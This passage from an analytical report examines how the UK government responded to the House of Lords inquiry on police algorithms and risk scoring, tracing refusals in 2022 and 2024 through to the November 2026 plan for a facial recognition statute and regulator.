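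Grace could plausibly have influenced the peers through Marion Oswald, their specialist adviser. The two had worked together on HART and on the West Midlands ethics committee, and *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* shows that both sent evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life. Grace also notes that another Lords committee, on artificial intelligence, favourably cited the ALGO-CARE framework, part of Grace's earlier work, in April 2018. But Oswald was an expert in the same field and did not need to get these ideas from Grace. Their shared work makes it difficult to say which of them, if either, influenced a given recommendation.

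### The evidence on local ethics committees

The West Midlands committee is the most likely model for the Committee's local panels, since the peers watched one of its meetings and received a private briefing on its work. Grace had called the arrival of such committees "a vital shift" in the debate about police algorithms. In 2022, however, nobody had fully assessed the West Midlands committee's effect.

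*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) set out to fill this gap with a study that included 26 interviews and that the researchers called preliminary. In *Bridging the gap*, an article about the study, Oswald, who chaired the West Midlands committee, suggests steps to improve results there and in other forces that want a similar committee.

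The study was not independent of the committee, since Oswald led the research while chairing it, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner also lists Claire Paterson-Young as a member. Insiders know which questions to ask and can often get better access, but they have an interest in the answer, and people may be less frank with a colleague. Interviews can show how people think the committee affected a project, but not what the force would have done without it. Researchers could learn more about the committee's impact by following each piece of advice through to the finished tool, or by comparing the West Midlands with similar forces that have no such committee.

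One committee is also limited evidence of whether dozens would work. If all 43 forces set up committees as large as the 14-member one in the West Midlands, they would need about 600 people, many of them with scarce technical skills. Most forces did not use advanced algorithms at the time of the inquiry, so some committees would have had little to do. Regional committees, which the peers' proposal allowed, would need far fewer members in total, and each would review more cases.

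Later evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of expertise. In September 2023 a representative of the National Police Chiefs' Council said that the police already had local ethics committees, four regional ones and a national one. These usually dealt with ethical dilemmas, and their members lacked the technical knowledge to advise on new technology or complex data. A law requiring every force to have a committee would not supply that knowledge. The Committee's national body could help by testing the software centrally, leaving local members to judge whether their force had a good reason to use it.

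## How the government responded, and what changed by 2026

In June 2022 the government refused to legislate for police algorithms, and in 2024 it was still defending the existing law. In November 2026 a government of a different party promised a statute and a new regulator for facial recognition and similar technologies. The promise probably does not cover the risk scores central to Grace's work.

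### The minister's evidence

Kit Malthouse, then policing minister, argued to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee on 12 January 2022 that a "web of legislation" already governed the tools. It included the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the main statute on police powers. He wanted Parliament to set broad principles and leave the detail to guidance, because he said technology was changing too fast for detailed law to keep up. He compared this to the use of force, where the law states principles but does not prescribe how an officer may escalate.

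Baroness Chakrabarti, a former director of Liberty, replied that statutes regulated arrests and searches, while some of the new technology was more intrusive and had no statute of its own. She asked whether transparency, at least, should be a legal duty. Malthouse said he was "not saying no" and would keep it under review.

One of Malthouse's examples was a risk-scoring tool to predict who was likely to commit murder. If Lancashire Police wanted one, he said, the force would not necessarily tell him, but it would tell its police and crime commissioner, comply with the general Acts and think about any local ethics committee. Baroness Hamwee asked whether the person concerned could understand how the software had reached its prediction. Malthouse said yes, "if they need to know", but that the police would not want to alert criminals to surveillance. A force can, however, explain how its scoring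 system works, as Grace wanted, without telling a suspect their score.

Malthouse also cited ALGO-CARE, the voluntary framework that came out of research Grace co-wrote, as a sign that the police were committed to transparency. Grace had already concluded that voluntary measures were not enough.

His final safeguard was the courts. Motorists had once brought in experts to dispute whether speed cameras were properly calibrated, and he expected defendants to challenge newer technology in the same way, even if the seller wanted to keep its workings secret. That is reasonable for technology that produces trial evidence, but it doesn't help much with a program used to decide where officers patrol or which crimes they investigate, because the prosecution doesn't need to put its output before a jury. A burglary that E-BIT ranks as hard to solve may never go to trial.

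Baroness Primarolo asked how the government could know whether the tools worked without proper evaluation. Malthouse described Operation Orochi, in which police used phone data to link drug dealers to their phones. He said police had arrested more than 7,400 people and over 90% of those who came to court had pleaded guilty, so he did not need an academic evaluation. But a prediction is much harder to check than phone evidence about something that has already happened, which a defendant can contest. Nobody knows what a person rated high risk would have done if the police had left them alone.

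### The refusals of June 2022

The UK government published its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* on 23 June 2022. It rejected all the Committee's main proposals. According to Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations*, it claimed that there was already "a comprehensive network of checks and balances". It also urged the peers to take a long-term view, because fingerprints and DNA had once been controversial too. That comparison partly supports the Committee, since Parliament has passed specific rules on when the police can take and keep both.

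Hamwee (2022) wrote to Priti Patel, the home secretary, on 6 July. Hamwee later told the Lords that "disheartened" was the strongest word she could politely use in the letter. Peers debated the response on 28 November 2022, and Lord Sharpe, a Home Office minister, replied for the government. Parallel Parliament records criticism from members of all three main parties, including two Conservatives who had sat on the Committee.

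The government said that existing law required safe and ethical use of new technology. Chakrabarti reminded the Lords that Parliament had passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act after the Brixton riots, when many communities had lost trust in the police, and asked ministers to act before a scandal this time. Sharpe said the government would legislate "when the need is clear", and noted that it had already put the forensic science regulator on a statutory footing. Both sides therefore accepted that Parliament could regulate police science, but they disagreed about whether police algorithms needed a statute yet.

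Instead of a new national body, the government relied on existing ones, particularly the police inspectorate, and on police and crime commissioners, who answer to local voters. It also objected that moratoriums would take a lot of resources and delay new equipment. Lord Hunt, a Conservative, thought commissioners lacked the expertise to oversee fast-moving technology and, because of low turnout at some of their elections, the authority to do so. Primarolo pointed to the health service, where a national institute assesses whether drugs work. Sharpe accepted that there was a risk of overlap and confusion among the existing bodies. He planned to address this through a data protection bill, which never became law. It would have simplified oversight of biometrics and surveillance cameras, partly by abolishing the post of Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

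The government said that certification could create false confidence and be "prohibitively costly". Sharpe added that bad actors might game the standards and that police forces might use a certificate as an excuse not to judge each use themselves. Hamwee answered that forces would still have to decide whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate. The government's worry is reasonable, but without certification a force may have little except the seller's claims to judge a product by. Baroness Sanderson, the other Conservative, quoted evidence from NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, that sellers of machine learning products often made unproven claims about them.

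The government accepted certification for mature technology. Malthouse told the peers that he regularly received new speed cameras to certify. But he wanted forces to be free to experiment with newer products, and sometimes to fail. When a risk-scoring tool fails, some of the harm falls on the people it scores wrongly.

**The register and statutory transparency.** The government argued that a legal duty might limit the police to publishing only what the statute required. Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat, called this and the other reasons "remarkably weak", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. Parliament could set a minimum and leave forces free to publish more. Malthouse had earlier raised a better objection to a register, that some software is commercially confidential. That is a reason not to publish the code, but a register could still list each tool's name, purpose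 and users.

Sharpe told the Lords that transparency was "not optional" but refused to make rules for it, saying they could turn it into a "tick-box exercise", as Parallel Parliament records. Several police forces were then exploring how the algorithmic transparency standard might work for them, and the Home Office was taking part in a pilot for its own tools, but none of this required forces to publish anything. This refusal damaged Grace's aims more than any other, because compulsory disclosure was Grace's most consistent demand after 2019.

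The government's response described ethics groups as useful advisers but refused to require them or give them a basis in statute, arguing that only MPs and police and crime commissioners had a mandate to act for the public. Malthouse had told the inquiry that local committees were a good idea and that Parliament was the national ethics committee. Hamwee doubted that Parliament was qualified for that role. The government's argument works against a committee that can veto a tool, but it is much weaker against one that only advises, like the West Midlands committee.

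**Training.** The government said it could not compel the police and judges to train, because training was up to the College of Policing and the Judicial College. Sanderson repeated a comparison she had heard at a conference, that a car needs a roadworthiness test but its driver also needs a licence. Sharpe replied that new College guidance required chief officers to ensure that staff were trained to use live facial recognition. That guidance did not cover officers who used risk scores.

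The government did agree to work towards better long-term research and evaluation of predictive algorithms. It also said it would simplify oversight where this was likely to help. Sharpe pointed to the recently appointed police chief scientific adviser, who was preparing a science and technology strategy.

The government spent much of its response arguing for the technology's benefits. It cited South Wales Police, which saved an estimated £230,000 a year by running facial recognition on existing images, according to Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition*. It also cited the Child Abuse Image Database, which cut the time needed to review 10,000 images from up to three days to an hour. Sanderson, who had worked on child abuse policy at the Home Office, agreed that the database had transformed investigations, but said it was a poor guide to the rest of the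 market. The Home Office had helped to build the database and had piloted it before every force adopted it, whereas the peers were worried about tools that forces bought on their own.

The government also distinguished software that supports a decision from software that makes one, and promised that humans would still decide whom to arrest or charge. Lord Blunkett, a former home secretary, had already raised with Malthouse the difficulty that an officer can defer to software. He gave the example of a car he had been in whose driver followed the satnav into a field.

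### Who can go to court

Ministers had said more than once that people could settle disputes about the technology in court. Hamwee pointed out in the debate that "nothing goes to court unless someone takes it there", which requires determination, emotional energy and money. Even then, the judges would rule on the case before them, not evaluate the technology as a whole. In the Bridges case, for example, the claimant had Liberty's support, but the Court of Appeal gave its judgment more than two and a half years after the first deployment, and the ruling did not affect other police tools.

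Sharpe largely conceded the point about cost, calling litigation "resource-intensive" and best kept for exceptional circumstances. He suggested that people complain to the police inspectorate, the police complaints body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission or the Information Commissioner, depending on what had gone wrong. This list of bodies was close to the confusion that the Committee had complained about. Sharpe also assumed that people would know that software had affected them. Grace thought the existing law was not enough mainly because they might not know.

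Asked whether the technology worked, Sharpe gave facial recognition as his example, so his answer did not show that tools for predicting crime worked. He said South Wales Police was making about 100 identifications a month from existing images, and he cited the arrests from the live trials. He dismissed Bridges as a "compliance failure" and said new guidance had since clarified where forces could use the cameras and whom they could look for.

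### Narrowing to facial recognition

The Committee later held a short investigation of live facial recognition, and Hamwee (2024) sent its conclusions to James Cleverly, then home secretary, on 26 January 2024. According to Security World Market's *Urgent call for future proofed regulations for the use of LFR*, the peers had found no clear legal foundation for the cameras, no rigorous standards and no consistent training. They asked for a clear basis in law and a legislative framework. This would have met Grace's aim of specific legislation, but only for one technology.

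By March 2024, the government had not changed its position. On 20 March, Philp (2024), the policing minister, told Privacy International and other campaigners that a "comprehensive legal framework" governed facial recognition. The Home Office had also used the word "comprehensive" in 2021. The UK government's *Government's response to the Committee's letter of 26 January 2024* (2024) followed five days later. Computer Weekly reports that the government answered each recommendation by saying either that current oversight was sufficient or that the work was already under way.

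Risk scoring came up directly in June 2025, when the Green MP Siân Berry tried to add a ban on predictive policing to the Crime and Policing Bill. The Commons passed the Bill without the ban. Grace had not asked for a ban of this kind.

Facial recognition probably received more attention than risk-scoring tools because people can see the cameras. The government had refused to create the register that would have made risk-scoring tools easier to find.

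### The consultation and the plan for a statute

On 4 December 2025, the Labour government elected in July 2024 opened the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which also covered facial recognition and "similar technologies". In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the minister asked whether the framework should include "biometric, inferential, and object recognition tools". According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the government used the consultation to propose a single oversight body that would take over the roles of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said that a government that took the consultation seriously would stop the police using facial recognition until the consultation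 was over, rather than pay for more of the technology.

The question about "inferential" tools mattered for risk scores because the word, read broadly, could include software that infers from police records how likely someone is to offend. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the law to define its scope by what a tool does, and to cover any police tool that classifies people, infers information about them or profiles them. That definition would have covered both HART and the Gangs Violence Matrix.

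Academics also responded, including Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*. Marion Oswald had advised the Lords inquiry, and Carole McCartney had given evidence to it. Grace was not one of the response's 13 signatories.

The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. Its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, announced that the government would legislate to give the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and to set up an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

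This was a clear change of position. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a press release from the same day, called the existing rules a "vast patchwork system". It promised:

- a law under which police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people might be in the area
- independent testing for bias by age, gender and race
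- a statutory code of practice that all forces would have to follow
- a regulator that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.

The first two promises address the failings over locations and bias testing in the Bridges case, but leave open whom a force may put on a watchlist. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had to submit to a check but were not arrested for a breach. A law that allows the cameras only where "wanted people" might be present could limit such checks tightly or loosely, depending on how Parliament defines "wanted".

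The government was expanding live facial recognition before the new rules existed. It had spent £11 million to triple the number of vans equipped with it. It also reported 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026, and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because it might have happened anyway.

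For facial recognition, the plan meets several of Grace's aims, with a dedicated statute, a binding code and something close to the single specialist regulator that Grace preferred in 2019. The code would apply to all forces, but the government has not said whether it would have a separate part for each main use, as Grace wanted. The government also did not announce that a judge would have to approve a tool before a force adopts it. An injunction would involve a judge only after a force had broken the rules. The government did not promise a public register in its press release either.

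The plan probably does not cover risk scoring. The press release says that "any technologies" the police use must pass independent tests for bias, and that the regulator will oversee "current and future technologies", which, taken literally, would include HART. But the formal response limits the framework to biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies, and describes its purpose as helping forces adopt "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". A score calculated from old arrest records is neither biometric nor overt. A force that wanted to score 300,000 people for risk of violence would therefore still rely mainly on the general law that Grace criticised in 2021.

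The plan is closer to the Ryder Review, an independent legal review of June 2022, than to *Technology rules?*. That review called for a new oversight body and a statute on biometrics covering public bodies and companies. The government now wants both, with a separate code for businesses such as shops. It has not adopted the Committee's broader idea of one set of principles for every advanced tool in the justice system.

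William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but thought it lacked detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), Webster asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, who would decide whether a given technology works, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Webster also thought it essential that Parliament could add other technologies to the framework later, which might eventually include risk scores. Webster expected the details in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.
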